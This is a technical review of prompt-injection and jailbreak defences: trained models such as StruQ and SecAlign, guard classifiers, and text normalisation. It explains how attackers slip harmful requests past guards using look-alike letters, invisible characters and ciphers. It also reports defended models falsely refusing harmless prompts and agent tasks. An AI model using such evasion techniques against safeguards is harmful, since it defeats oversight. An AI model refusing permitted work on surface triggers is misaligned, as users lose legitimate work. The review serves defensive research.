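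Some defences are separate classifiers, often called prompt guards. Others train the agent's own model to resist attacks. StruQ uses delimiters to separate instructions from data and trains the model on that format. SecAlign shows the model a safe and an unsafe response to the same attack and trains it to prefer the safe one. Meta has released its own version, Meta SecAlign. The refusals of these trained models work like a classifier's verdicts and can come to depend on triggers, as the verdicts of chat guards do.

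### Late positions and suspicious words

Known attacks tend to come late in the prompt, and many explicitly order the model to disregard earlier instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether defences react to these features in harmless prompts. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the undefended model refused 0.5% and 4%. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1% and 90%. An injection also looks roughly like a second, unrelated task, so some of these refusals may be close to what the defences were trained to do.

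The researchers also gave five prompt guards 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. LakeraGuard flagged 58.5% of these prompts, and still flagged 47.7% after the researchers removed the words. It flagged only 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts, so something other than the words must have caused most of the gap. Removing the words had a larger effect on ProtectAI's guard, lowering its rate from 53.9% to 23.8%, most of the way to its 13.8% on ordinary prompts.

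### Attacks without the usual marks

*The Autonomy Tax*, by Shawn Li and Yue Zhao, examines how the same defences affect agents. To test attacks that lack the usual marks, the researchers ran six models on 1,000 prompts and selected 350. They chose 160 attacks that an undefended model had refused and a defended one had complied with, and 129 that had got past several defended models. These attacks disguise their purpose, encode the text, or embed an instruction in another task. The remaining 61 prompts are harmless technical texts with words like "ignore" and "override", such as an explanation of how to ignore whitespace when comparing files.

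The table gives the results on these prompts, along with results on 97 agent tasks from AgentDojo.

| Model and defence | Attacks refused | Harmless texts refused | Valid first steps in tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 82.7% | 0.0% | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% | 52.6% | 63.9% |
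| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 79.6% | 0.6% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign | 68.0% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B, undefended | 12.8% | 0.0% | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 18.0% | 54.5% | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 6.6% | 36.1% | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The headline figures cover fewer models than they seem to. The 73–86% success rate for attacks applies only to StruQ and SecAlign on Llama 3, and it leaves out one of the three attack classes for StruQ, where the rate was 68%. The 45–56 point drop in detection also comes from those two Llama 3 models. On Mistral, StruQ gained 5 points and SecAlign lost 6, while Meta SecAlign lost 12 on Llama 3.1. The 25–71% range for harmless texts covers StruQ and SecAlign on both Llama 3 and Mistral, but it excludes Meta SecAlign, whose 0.2% apparently comes from a different, larger set of prompts.

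The StruQ figures are also inconsistent. StruQ missed 68%, 78% and 86% of the attacks in the three classes but only 62.6% overall, which is impossible if the classes make up the whole set.

A bigger problem is that the researchers chose prompts that defended models had already got wrong. They selected every attack because at least one defended model had missed it, and by the paper's definition the harmless texts are ones that an undefended model accepted and a defended one refused. The paper acknowledges that the set characterises kinds of failure and does not estimate overall performance. Some of the attacks also come as requests from the user, whom these defences train the model to trust, so the defences are arguably not meant to stop them.

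The results still show that defence training can make a model worse at resisting some attacks, since the undefended model had refused 160 of them. Tests on harmless texts that all contained suspicious words also suggest what the training taught the models to refuse. StruQ on Llama 3 refused about 70% of these texts, whether or not they were about security. SecAlign refused 14 of the 31 security texts but only 1 of the other 30. It seems to need both a suspicious word and a security topic, so it still relies on a trigger, though a narrower one.

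### How one refusal ends a task

A false refusal in a chat costs the user one answer. In an agent it can cost the whole task, because later steps need the results of earlier ones. If a single refusal ends the task and refusals are independent, then:

**Share of tasks that survive = (1 − false refusal rate per step)^(number of steps)**

With a false refusal rate of 5% per step, only 77% of five-step tasks and 60% of ten-step tasks survive.

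Agent software often lets the model try again after a refusal. This helps with random refusals, but usually not with those caused by something in the text, because the same text is still there on the next try. In one example from *The Autonomy Tax*, the agent had to check a bank balance and move money to savings if there was enough. Mistral with SecAlign checked the balance, then declined to continue nine times in a row, until it ran out of steps. The undefended Llama 3 model finished the same task in three steps.

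SecAlign refused the first step in 46–47% of the AgentDojo tasks, before the agent had read any outside text that could contain an injection. StruQ's first steps mostly failed because they produced tool calls that the software couldn't parse. On Llama 3, SecAlign also raised the average number of steps per task from 5.3 to 7.8, so the agent used more computation while completing less.

A failed first step does not always make the whole task fail. Llama 3 with StruQ failed the first step in 77% of tasks but still completed 80%, so most of the retries must have worked. Meta SecAlign's completion rate was within a percentage point of undefended Llama 3's, which suggests that the damage depends on how the defence is trained. In the paper's sample training case for SecAlign, the user asks for a file's contents, and the preferred response refuses to follow the planted instruction but does not list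 the contents. A model trained on many such cases could easily learn to refuse file tasks.

The completion rates look too high. For every model, completed tasks and timeouts add up to 100%, which would mean that no agent ever finished with a wrong answer. "Completed" may mean only that the agent ended the task, correctly or not.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of how much a defence can reduce an agent's usefulness. On AgentDojo, adding a separate injection detector to GPT-4o reduced successful attacks from 58% to 8%, but it also reduced the share of tasks solved when there was no attack from 83% to 41%. On τ-bench, a benchmark of tasks that involve a conversation, successful attacks fell from 56% to 0%, mostly because the agent got so little done; the share of tasks it solved fell from 52% to 7%.

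A defence can avoid some of this drawback by letting the task continue. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a "sanitizer", a language model that removes suspicious instructions from each tool result and passes on the rest. With it, GPT-4o solved 74% of the AgentDojo tasks and none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded. This requires an extra model call for every tool result. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) use a guard model called TS-Guard to check each tool call before it runs and give the agent feedback. They report 65% fewer harmful calls on average and about 10% more completed harmless tasks under attack. Both sets of results come from the teams that built the systems.

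### What a tag or a tool name can predict

If defences learn the marks of known attacks, a benchmark full of the same marks will give them a high score. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, propose checking for this at three levels:

1. Can a simple rule that looks at one feature predict the benchmark's labels?
2. Do a guard's verdicts vary with that feature?
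3. Does the verdict change when only the feature changes and the action stays the same?

The first test used two sets of records that Mou and colleagues had derived from AgentDojo and AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful behaviour by agents. Each record is one step of a task, labelled safe or unsafe.

AgentDojo's attack templates wrap planted text in a specific pair of tags. These tags appear in the history of all 352 unsafe steps and 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that flags every step with the tags in its history therefore has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 37%. If the rule also requires the tool's name to start with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete", it has an F1 of 80.2 and a recall of 97.2%.

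A rule that labels each step only by whether its tool was usually safe or unsafe in the training data does even better, with an F1 of 90.1. It uses neither the user's request nor the planted text. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger left a domain such as banking out of the training data and tested on it, F1 fell to 49.5. Only 17% of the steps used a tool whose name also occurred in another domain. Among the other steps, the rule missed all 209 unsafe ones.

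In the AgentHarm records, 525 of the 731 steps are unsafe, so flagging every step gives an F1 of 83.6, which makes TS-Guard's 90.2 less impressive. Harmful tasks average 7.3 steps each and harmless ones 1.7, so long harmful tasks weigh heavily in the score. If every task counts equally, TS-Guard's F1 drops to 71.9, but flagging everything scores only about 53.5, because 72 of the 197 tasks are harmful. TS-Guard's lead over flagging everything therefore grows from 6.6 points to about 18.4.

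### A shortcut that is there and a guard that uses it

None of this proves that any guard relies on tags or tool names, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger stress, and their other two tests show why. Claude Haiku 4.5, which they had prompted to act as a guard, blocked 74% of safe AgentDojo steps with the tags and 0.4% of those without. The gap for the six other guards was 4 to 10 points, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 10. However, steps with the tags also differ in their requests and histories, and a guard could be reacting to those.

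The third test used 64 steps that contained the tags, half of them safe, and made small edits to them. Rewording the tags lowered Haiku's blocking rate by 8.3 points, and replacing tool names with meaningless codes raised it by 11.5. Changing only the spacing, as a control, lowered it by 1.6. The first two edits changed Luna's rate by 0 and 1 points, and a compressed copy of TS-Guard changed 3 of its 64 verdicts when the tags changed. All three guards could have used the same shortcut, but only Haiku reacted strongly to the edits.

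Even Haiku's reaction may not be a mistake. The tags mark text as coming from outside, which a guard should consider, and the new wording made this more explicit. Haiku also blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the edits affected only its false alarms.

Another check used tool calls from the AgentHarm records that appear with identical names and arguments in both a harmful task and a harmless one. TS-Guard gave the harmful versions a mean risk score of 0.92 and the harmless ones 0.41, a distinction it could not have made from the tool name alone.

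### When a high score is evidence of coverage

The AgentDojo records can't show whether a guard would catch an attack without the tags, because they contain no such attack. To test this, a benchmark needs unsafe steps that lack each suspicious feature and safe steps that have it, with the same tools used in both. Its builders also have to choose the attacks without checking which ones the defended models miss. Otherwise the score mostly reflects how the attacks were chosen, as in *The Autonomy Tax*.

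The test data should come from sources that were not used to train the guard. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on model activations from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. A probe on Llama 3.1 had an AUC of 0.996 when tested in the usual way, on new examples from the same datasets. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. Most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can usually get the label right just by recognising the dataset. A simple classifier could identify the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, but this result does not favour his own probes.

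Reports of a defence's score must also include its false positive rate and, for agents, the share of tasks solved with and without attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) fixes one threshold at a low false positive rate and keeps it for every dataset. For agents, the benchmark must measure task success properly. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found AgentDojo tasks in which the planted text had overwritten information the agent needed, such as the amount of a bill, so the agent failed even if it ignored the attack. Fixing such errors raised the share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o solved under attack from 61% to 72%.

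Even such a benchmark leaves out attackers who adapt, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues added new attacks to AgentDojo's Slack tasks. These did not rely on fixed wording and, in the last round, changed in response to the defence. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, had let through 8% of the benchmark's own attacks, but 75.5% succeeded once the new ones were added. The rate for the team's own sanitizer rose from 0% to 30%.

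## Text in unusual characters: what Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard read

An attacker can also keep the wording of a harmful request and change only its characters. Computers store each character as a number assigned by the Unicode standard. Some letters from different alphabets look identical on screen but have different numbers, and some Unicode characters are invisible. A person may see no difference when a sentence contains look-alike letters or hidden characters, but a guard model receives different input. Ciphers change the text more, so the reader has to decode it first.

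### Why a changed character changes the tokens

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary of pieces that were common in its training text. A common word is often a single token. If someone replaces one letter with a look-alike character, the word no longer matches its vocabulary entry, and the tokenizer splits it into shorter pieces that rarely appeared together in the guard's training data.

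*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares five families of tokenizers. Replacing a single character changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as leaving out a word. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that such changes disrupt whole-word tokenizers more than those that use smaller pieces. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a detector of AI-written text caught every sample until the experimenters swapped in look-alike letters. Changing 5% of the characters let 13% of the samples past the detector, and changing 20% let 41% past. Changing more made no further difference.

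The protected chat model may understand text that its guard does not. *Broken-Token* (2025) calls it a critical flaw that guards often fail to recognise a harmful request in a cipher that the chat model can interpret. The chat model is usually larger than its guard, and it can work through a text before answering, while a guard like Llama Guard 3 classifies it almost immediately.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, the model underlying Llama Guard 3, and Mistral 7B, which they treated as the base of WildGuard, to decode prompts written in 19 encodings. Llama failed every time on 12 of the encodings, and Mistral on 14.

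### Two ways to miss a disguised prompt

When a guard passes a disguised harmful prompt, it may have failed to represent the harmful content internally, or it may have represented the content and still labeled the prompt "safe". The share of attacks blocked doesn't distinguish these two failures, but they need different repairs. Training the guard to give better verdicts should help if it already represents the harmful content, but can't recover information it never extracted. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell the two failures apart in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

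The researchers used 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. They presented each prompt in plain text and in all 19 encodings: 12 ciphers and similar codes, 2 changes to the order of the text, and 5 changes to the characters themselves. A short line before each encoded prompt named the encoding. The guard processed each version once, and the researchers took two readings from that pass.

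One reading came from an activation probe trained to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in plain text, then applied unchanged to the encoded ones. They did not retrain it on encoded prompts because it could have learned a shortcut. They tried probes at 32 layers and two positions in the text, and used the best of the 64 combinations for each encoding. The probe counted a prompt as harmful if it scored higher than 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding.

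The other reading was the verdict. The guard blocked a prompt if it gave the label for "unsafe" a higher score than the label for "safe". The two readings together give four outcomes:

| | Guard answers "unsafe" | Guard answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds harmful content | Blocked on content | Represented but not blocked |
| Probe finds none | Blocked without being represented | Never represented |

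The researchers recorded the internal reading as unmeasured for encodings on which they could not show that the probe worked. On those encodings, the probe might find nothing even if the guard represented the content.

The verdicts do not depend on the probe. The harmless figures below follow from the published gaps between the two groups.

| Prompts blocked, out of 100 | Llama Guard 3, harmful | Llama Guard 3, harmless | WildGuard, harmful | WildGuard, harmless |
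|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 | 23 | 99 | 45 |
| Look-alike characters | 92 | 39 | 75 | 23 |
| Invisible characters inserted | 83 | 29 | 71 | 23 |
| Ciphers and similar codes | 0–2 | – | 0 | – |

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard still caught most of the prompts with altered characters, but they missed nearly all of those written in cipher. The false alarm rates on plain text are high partly because the benchmark's harmless prompts deal with the same sensitive topics as its harmful ones.

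### How the controls shrank the result

A common way to check a probe is to shuffle the labels many times and see whether the probe scores higher with the real ones. The probe passed this test on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and on 12 for WildGuard. But Llama 3.1, the base model of Llama Guard 3, could decode only 7 of the encodings at all, and Mistral, the base model of WildGuard, only 5. If a guard can't decode what its base model can't, at least 10 of the passes for Llama Guard 3 and 7 of those for WildGuard are false positives.

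One cause was that the harmful prompts were longer, averaging 86 characters against 74 for the harmless ones, and this difference remains in every encoding. Length alone distinguishes the two groups with an AUC of 0.654, so a probe can do better than chance without any information about the content. When the researchers shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, the number of measurable encodings fell to 6 for Llama Guard 3 and 7 for WildGuard.

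They then checked the probe's scores on encodings that the base model could not decode. Any success there presumably came from something other than decoded content, so they used those scores to set a minimum that the other encodings had to exceed, which left four encodings per guard.

This step removed the study's most striking result. Llama 3.1 could not decode any prompt in one cipher, and the probe's score on that cipher was only a few thousandths higher than on the other encodings Llama 3.1 could not decode. Without this control, an audit could have reported from the probe's results that Llama Guard 3 represented the harmful content of 77 out of 100 prompts in that cipher and still classified all of them as safe.

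The last control tested whether the probe relied on memorised prompts. The probe had been trained on plain-text versions of the same 200 prompts, so it could have matched each encoded prompt to its memorised label. Zhang and colleagues retrained the probe on half of the plain prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, using 200 random splits. The highest AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. One more encoding failed this control for Llama Guard 3, leaving 3 for that guard and 4 for WildGuard.

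As a separate control, the researchers put the line naming the encoding in front of plain prompts, because that line might itself make a guard more likely to block. With the line for one encoding, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain prompts, but it blocked only 25 of 100 harmful prompts written in that encoding. The researchers therefore withdrew the encoding, which had shown the largest remaining failure, at 56 per 100. Their reasoning is debatable, because a guard that blocks harmless plain text more often than disguised harmful text could still represent the harmful content without using it in its verdict. However, the encoding was weak evidence anyway, since it had exceeded the minimum by only 0.004.

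### What survived

Three encodings remained for each guard, including one that only rearranged words and served as a comparison. With look-alike characters, Llama Guard 3 represented but did not block about 3 prompts per 100, and WildGuard about 4, but the results varied between splits and included zero. With inserted invisible characters, the figures were about 8 per 100 for Llama Guard 3 and 7 for WildGuard, and stayed above zero. Before the memory control, they were 17 and 23.

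The WildGuard figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the probe, by design, counts 25% of harmless prompts as harmful. WildGuard missed 29 harmful prompts with invisible characters, and the probe flagged about 7 of them (23%), roughly as many as it would have flagged if all 29 had been harmless. Llama Guard 3 missed 17 prompts, and the probe flagged about 8 of them (48%), which is better evidence but still involves only a handful of prompts. Zhang and colleagues regard both figures as lower bounds because the retrained probe misses some harmful content, but its false alarms raise both figures.

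The guards blocked almost none of the cipher prompts. The base models' failures make it likely that the guards could not read most of them, but the probe can't confirm this. It is also unclear whether either guard blocks prompts merely because they look encoded. The audit found little sign of this when it used a more generous threshold and the probe that had seen all the prompts, counting at most 1 prompt per 100 as blocked without being represented in each of the six remaining combinations of guard and encoding. With the stricter threshold and the memory control, the count rose to between 7 and 26 per 100.

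All of this evidence is correlational. A probe can show that a guard's activations contain information about harm, but not that this information affects the guard's verdict. Whether probes detect meaning at all is also disputed. Zhang and colleagues propose removing the relevant pattern from the activations and checking whether the verdict changes, but they have not yet done this.

### Cleaning up the characters

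For look-alike and invisible characters, a service may not need to know which of the two failures occurred, because it can restore the ordinary characters before the guard reads the text. If that worked perfectly, Llama Guard 3 would block about 98 of the harmful prompts with invisible characters instead of 83. WildGuard would block about 99 instead of 71, but its false alarms on the harmless prompts would also rise, from 23 to about 45, because it would be classifying plain text again.

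The standard method is Unicode normalisation, which the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines in several forms. NFC, a mild form, only merges different ways of storing the same character, such as an accented letter stored as one character or as a letter plus an accent. NFKC, a stronger form, also replaces wide letters, joined letters, superscripts and similar variants with ordinary characters. The Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly because it can change what a text means. It turns an i with a superscript 9 into "i9", and it removes the letter styles that some mathematical notation uses to distinguish quantities. It leaves ASCII text (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation) unchanged, so most program code is unaffected.

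Neither form merges look-alike letters from different alphabets. *Stringalign* (2026) explains that Unicode treats them as separate characters and lists them in their own tables. A service therefore also needs a replacement table, but a table that always turned Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would garble ordinary Russian. Converting only words that mix alphabets could avoid much of that harm.

Deleting invisible characters can damage text too. Some control how letters join in Indian scripts or combine several emoji into one, so *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) recommends removing specific suspicious patterns instead of all invisible characters. *Institutional Books* (2026) notes that another invisible character marks possible line breaks in languages without visible spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer. A service can limit the damage by cleaning only the copy that the guard reads and passing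 the original to the chat model, but the guard could still misjudge the altered text.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on a detector of AI-written text, describes the computing overhead of a full cleaning pipeline as negligible. It recommends cleaning text only when the detector is in use, because cleaning the training data removes the altered examples that the detector could have learned from.

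*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) measured how well text cleaning works with nine detectors of AI-written text. Inserted invisible characters made one detector flag 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-generated. Cleaning reduced this to 1.0% and restored 97% of the texts exactly. For look-alike letters, a table of 47 pairs brought detection back to between 86% and 104% of its original level. Unicode's much larger table reversed 98.0% of the substitutions, compared with 61.8% for the smaller table, but did not restore detection. It also increased false alarms on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors, presumably because it rewrites some ordinary characters.

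In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a similar test of a Polish safety classifier from the company Billennium, which labels text in five categories of harm. Six kinds of alteration, including look-alike letters, extra spaces and repeated letters, lowered its average F1 from 0.496 to 0.405. Cleaning the text first raised F1 to 0.473 and reduced the share of predictions changed by the alterations from 8.7% to 3.0%. After cleaning, look-alike letters changed no predictions. The cleaning step does not restore missing Polish accents, because they are hard to restore and the classifier performed well without them.

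Górski and colleagues point out that their cleaner reversed alterations they had made themselves, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. Every prompt in the test was also unsafe, so it can't measure whether cleaning causes false alarms on harmless text.

### Decoding before classification

Normalisation does not help with ciphers, because they use ordinary characters. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead put a decoder in front of Llama Guard 3. They developed it with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer assistant uses a language model. The decoder checks first for a common computer encoding, then for translation into a language that the guard handles poorly. Finally, it tries every key of a simple letter cipher and keeps the version that looks most like English. Llama Guard 3 then classifies the decoded text.

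The team also retrained the guard to recognise jailbreaks. They tested the system on ten jailbreak methods, three of which disguise the text in the ways that the decoder handles. Recall on these three rose as follows:

- Computer encoding: from 2.55% to 98.74%
- Letter cipher: from 4.84% to 84.91%
- Translation: from 32.73% to 76.33%

These figures include both changes to the guard. To find out how much each contributed, Yang and colleagues tested them separately on all ten methods. They report a combined score instead of the false positive rate:

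**Score = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))**

The false positive rates in this table follow from that formula.

| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Recall on jailbreaks | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.65% | 0.1% |
| With decoder | 76.23% | 0.1% |
| With retraining | 92.31% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.1% |

The decoder raised recall by almost 19 points with almost no additional false alarms. But the 2,000 safe prompts were ordinary English instructions, and the decoder is more likely to cause problems with other languages. In the published algorithm, a French or Polish prompt also goes through the letter-cipher step, which looks for the version that seems most like English. The guard could therefore receive a scrambled version of a harmless question. Translation can also lose or change a text's meaning, which may partly explain why recall was lowest there.

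Decoding added a median of 37.7 milliseconds to the guard's 333, or about 11%. Nearly all of that came from trying the keys of the letter cipher. The 0.5 milliseconds reported for translation probably reflects only the language check, because few test prompts needed translating and the translation relies on an outside service.

A decoder also covers only the encodings its developers thought of, and each additional one takes more time. *Broken-Token* proposes a more general check that measures the average number of characters per token. Encoded text usually breaks into many short tokens, so a low average suggests that the text is encoded. The check needs very little computation, but it relies on a trigger, and harmless text in a language that the tokenizer handles badly would presumably have a low average too. A small decoder cannot cover everything that a large model can read, either. Zhang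 and colleagues cite a proof that no filter much faster than the model it protects can catch every harmful prompt.

### Shared tokenizers and byte-level models

Another option is to give the guard the same tokenizer as the protected model, so that an altered word breaks into the same pieces for both. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* supports the idea indirectly. Nine models that turn text into numerical summaries varied by 14.2% in their response to changed characters, but models with the same tokenizer varied by only 5.6% or 8.6%, depending on the group. This option leaves the user's text unchanged, and the guard needs no extra computation unless the new tokenizer produces longer sequences. But the service needs a suitable guard for every family of models it runs.

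A small guard also does not gain a larger model's ability to decode text by sharing its tokenizer. Llama 3.1 8B presumably splits text the same way as its larger relatives, but it still could not read 12 of the 19 encodings. Meta changed the tokenization step in PromptGuard 2, a small classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes the new step as a defence against attacks that exploit how text splits into tokens.

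Byte-level models read the bytes that encode the text instead of using a vocabulary of words and word pieces, so changing a character alters only a few items in the sequence. The *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) averaged 8 points higher on noisy text than a token-based model trained on the same data. A character-level model in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* kept 70% of its performance when characters changed, compared with 49–55% for three token-based models.

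Results were less favourable in *MANTa* (2022), where byte-level models had no clear advantage on noisy text until they had trained on it. They then adapted well, while a token-based model's performance fell quickly as the noise increased. All of these experiments used general language tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about safety guards. A byte-level guard would still have to learn that two look-alike letters mean the same thing, and it would have to decode ciphers.

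The main drawback of byte-level models is speed. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) describes them as much slower because their sequences are longer. An English token often covers about four characters, so a simple byte-level guard would process roughly four times as many items. The difference can be greater for languages such as Hindi and Thai, whose characters take three bytes each in UTF-8. The Byte Latent Transformer avoids some of this extra processing by grouping bytes into larger units.

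### Retraining the verdict

Yang and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 on cases where it represents harmful content but still answers "safe". They added about 4 million trainable parameters and left the original 8 billion unchanged. The training took 58 minutes on two graphics cards and increased recall far more than the decoder did.

But the retrained guard may have learned to recognise the disguise instead of the content. The original guard caught an average of 13% of the prompts in the three disguised forms. To reach an overall recall of 92.31%, the retrained guard must have flagged at least 74% of them without the decoder, even if it caught every prompt from the other seven methods. It may have understood the content of some of these prompts, since the base model can read some encodings. However, all 940 training prompts were jailbreaks labelled "unsafe", with no harmless prompts in the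 same form.

Retraining can therefore raise recall by teaching a guard to treat the encoding itself as a trigger, even if the guard can't decode the text. The implied false positive rate of 0.9% would not reveal this, because none of the safe prompts in the test were encoded. Blocking all encoded text might be acceptable for Transurban's customer assistant, since few drivers need it to ask about a toll. A coding assistant that did the same would block prompts from developers who paste encoded data for ordinary reasons.

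## Training a guard to give the same verdict for the same meaning

Cleaning up characters doesn't stop an attacker who rewords a sentence, because there is no original spelling to restore. Nobody can list every way of saying something, so the guard itself has to give the same verdict whatever the wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), from Qualcomm AI Research, describes a way to train guards to do this. The method needs no human labels and, unlike rebalancing the training data, doesn't require knowing which words a guard relies on.

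### Measuring inconsistency

The method applies to guards that judge answers. Pinneri and Louizos collected a language model's answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. They had a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, rewrite each answer several times and discard the rewrites that changed the meaning. The guard estimated the probability that each version was safe and flagged those below 0.5. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, but the guard flagged the polite refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", which scored 0.41.

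The spread of the scores shows how much the wording matters, but a service mostly cares whether the verdict changes. The main measure is therefore the label flip rate:

**Label flip rate = answers with at least one paraphrase on the other side of the threshold ÷ all answers**

Pinneri and Louizos computed this rate for three groups of answers, according to the guard's score for the original wording: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more). They tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. With all six guards, confidently safe answers flipped less than 1% of the time, but confidently unsafe answers flipped 36% to 75% of the time. These guards may therefore often catch a harmful answer but miss at least one paraphrase of it. The rates for unsafe answers are rough because the groups were probably small: 35.71%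 matches 5 out of 14, and 53.12% matches 17 out of 32.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports much smaller effects for newer guards. Across six kinds of English rewording, verdicts changed at most 1.4 percentage points more often than in a placebo condition. Recall fell in only one case, by 1.3 points. Polite, wordy phrasing lowered one guard's false positive rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0. The two studies' results are closer than they seem because this one pools all paraphrases, while the label flip rate counts an answer if even one paraphrase changes its verdict. If each paraphrase had an independent 1.4% chance of flipping the verdict, about 13% of answers with ten paraphrases would flip at least once.

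Both measures assume that the paraphrases mean the same thing. Pinneri and Louizos checked their filter on 1,379 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Only 64% of the pairs the filter accepted met their standard for equivalence. Precision rose to 92% when they kept only acceptances with at least 98% confidence, but the filter then missed 93% of the real paraphrases. The filter is probably more precise in practice, because only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, while most rewrites made on request should be. If 80% of the rewrites were real paraphrases and the error rates stayed the same, about 96% of the accepted ones would be correct.

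Even so, some of the published pairs may not mean the same thing. Llama Guard 3 scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised people in, so there was some reason for the scores to differ.

Refusals written by people give cleaner evidence. The larger Llama Guard 3 gave each one an average score above 0.95 across many prompts. But 12 of the 19 alternative wordings scored more than 0.9 below the standard refusal on at least one prompt. Declining to answer is harmless whatever the prompt, so these low scores are clear mistakes, though apparently rare.

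### Setting a target without labels

For training, Pinneri and Louizos selected sets of paraphrases partly by how widely the guard's scores varied. At each step, the guard scores every version in a set, a rule turns these scores into one target, and the training moves each score towards it:

**Loss = average distance between each version's score and the set's target**

The simplest target is the mean of the paraphrases' scores, but it can teach the guard the wrong verdict. Suppose that five paraphrases of a harmful answer score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.97, and the guard flags the three lowest and passes the other two. The mean is 0.58, so training towards it would teach the guard to pass all five.

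Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target according to which end of the scores has the longer tail. They first convert each score to log-odds, log(score ÷ (1 − score)), which spreads out the scores near 0 and 1. They then compute the skew:

**Skew = (upper quartile + lower quartile − 2 × median) ÷ (upper quartile − lower quartile)**

In the example, the log-odds are −0.85, −0.62, −0.41, 2.20 and 3.48. The quartiles are the second and fourth values, so the skew is about 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1. A clearly positive skew means a few versions score much higher than the rest, so the rule sets the target at the 25th percentile, which is 0.35 here. The loss is (0.05 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.55 + 0.62) ÷ 5 = 0.254. Most of it comes from the two versions the guard wrongly passed, and training pulls their scores down towards 0.35.

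If the long tail is at the low end, the target is the 75th percentile. For roughly symmetric scores, it is slightly below the middle, such as the 40th percentile. The rule isn't always the more cautious choice, although Pinneri and Louizos call it conservative. In the mirror image of the example, the scores are 0.03, 0.10, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. Training toward the mean, 0.42, would teach the guard to flag all five versions. Under the rule, the target is 0.65 and the guard learns to pass them all, so if the answer is harmful, it will miss it in every wording.

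### What the training changed

The table gives results before and after training. Accuracy and calibration come from BeaverTails, a benchmark of answers with human safety labels.

| Guard | Flip rate, average of the three groups | Flip rate, all flagged answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
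| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.444 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.423 |

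The headline 58% reduction in inconsistency is based on the first column of flip rates. The average flip rate in that column can fall without any verdict becoming more consistent, because it also changes when answers move from one group to another. Temperature scaling divides all log-odds by the same number, so it never moves a score across 0.5. Yet when Pinneri and Louizos applied it to the untrained guards, the average flip rate fell from 36.1% to 21.1%, and ShieldGemma 2B's fell from 35.0% to 1.0%.

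They explain this in an appendix and also report flip rates split only at the threshold. The average rate for flagged answers then fell by about a third, from 68% to 45%, while the rate for answers that the guards passed rose from 1.6% to 2.6%. The training helps, but considerably less than the headline suggests.

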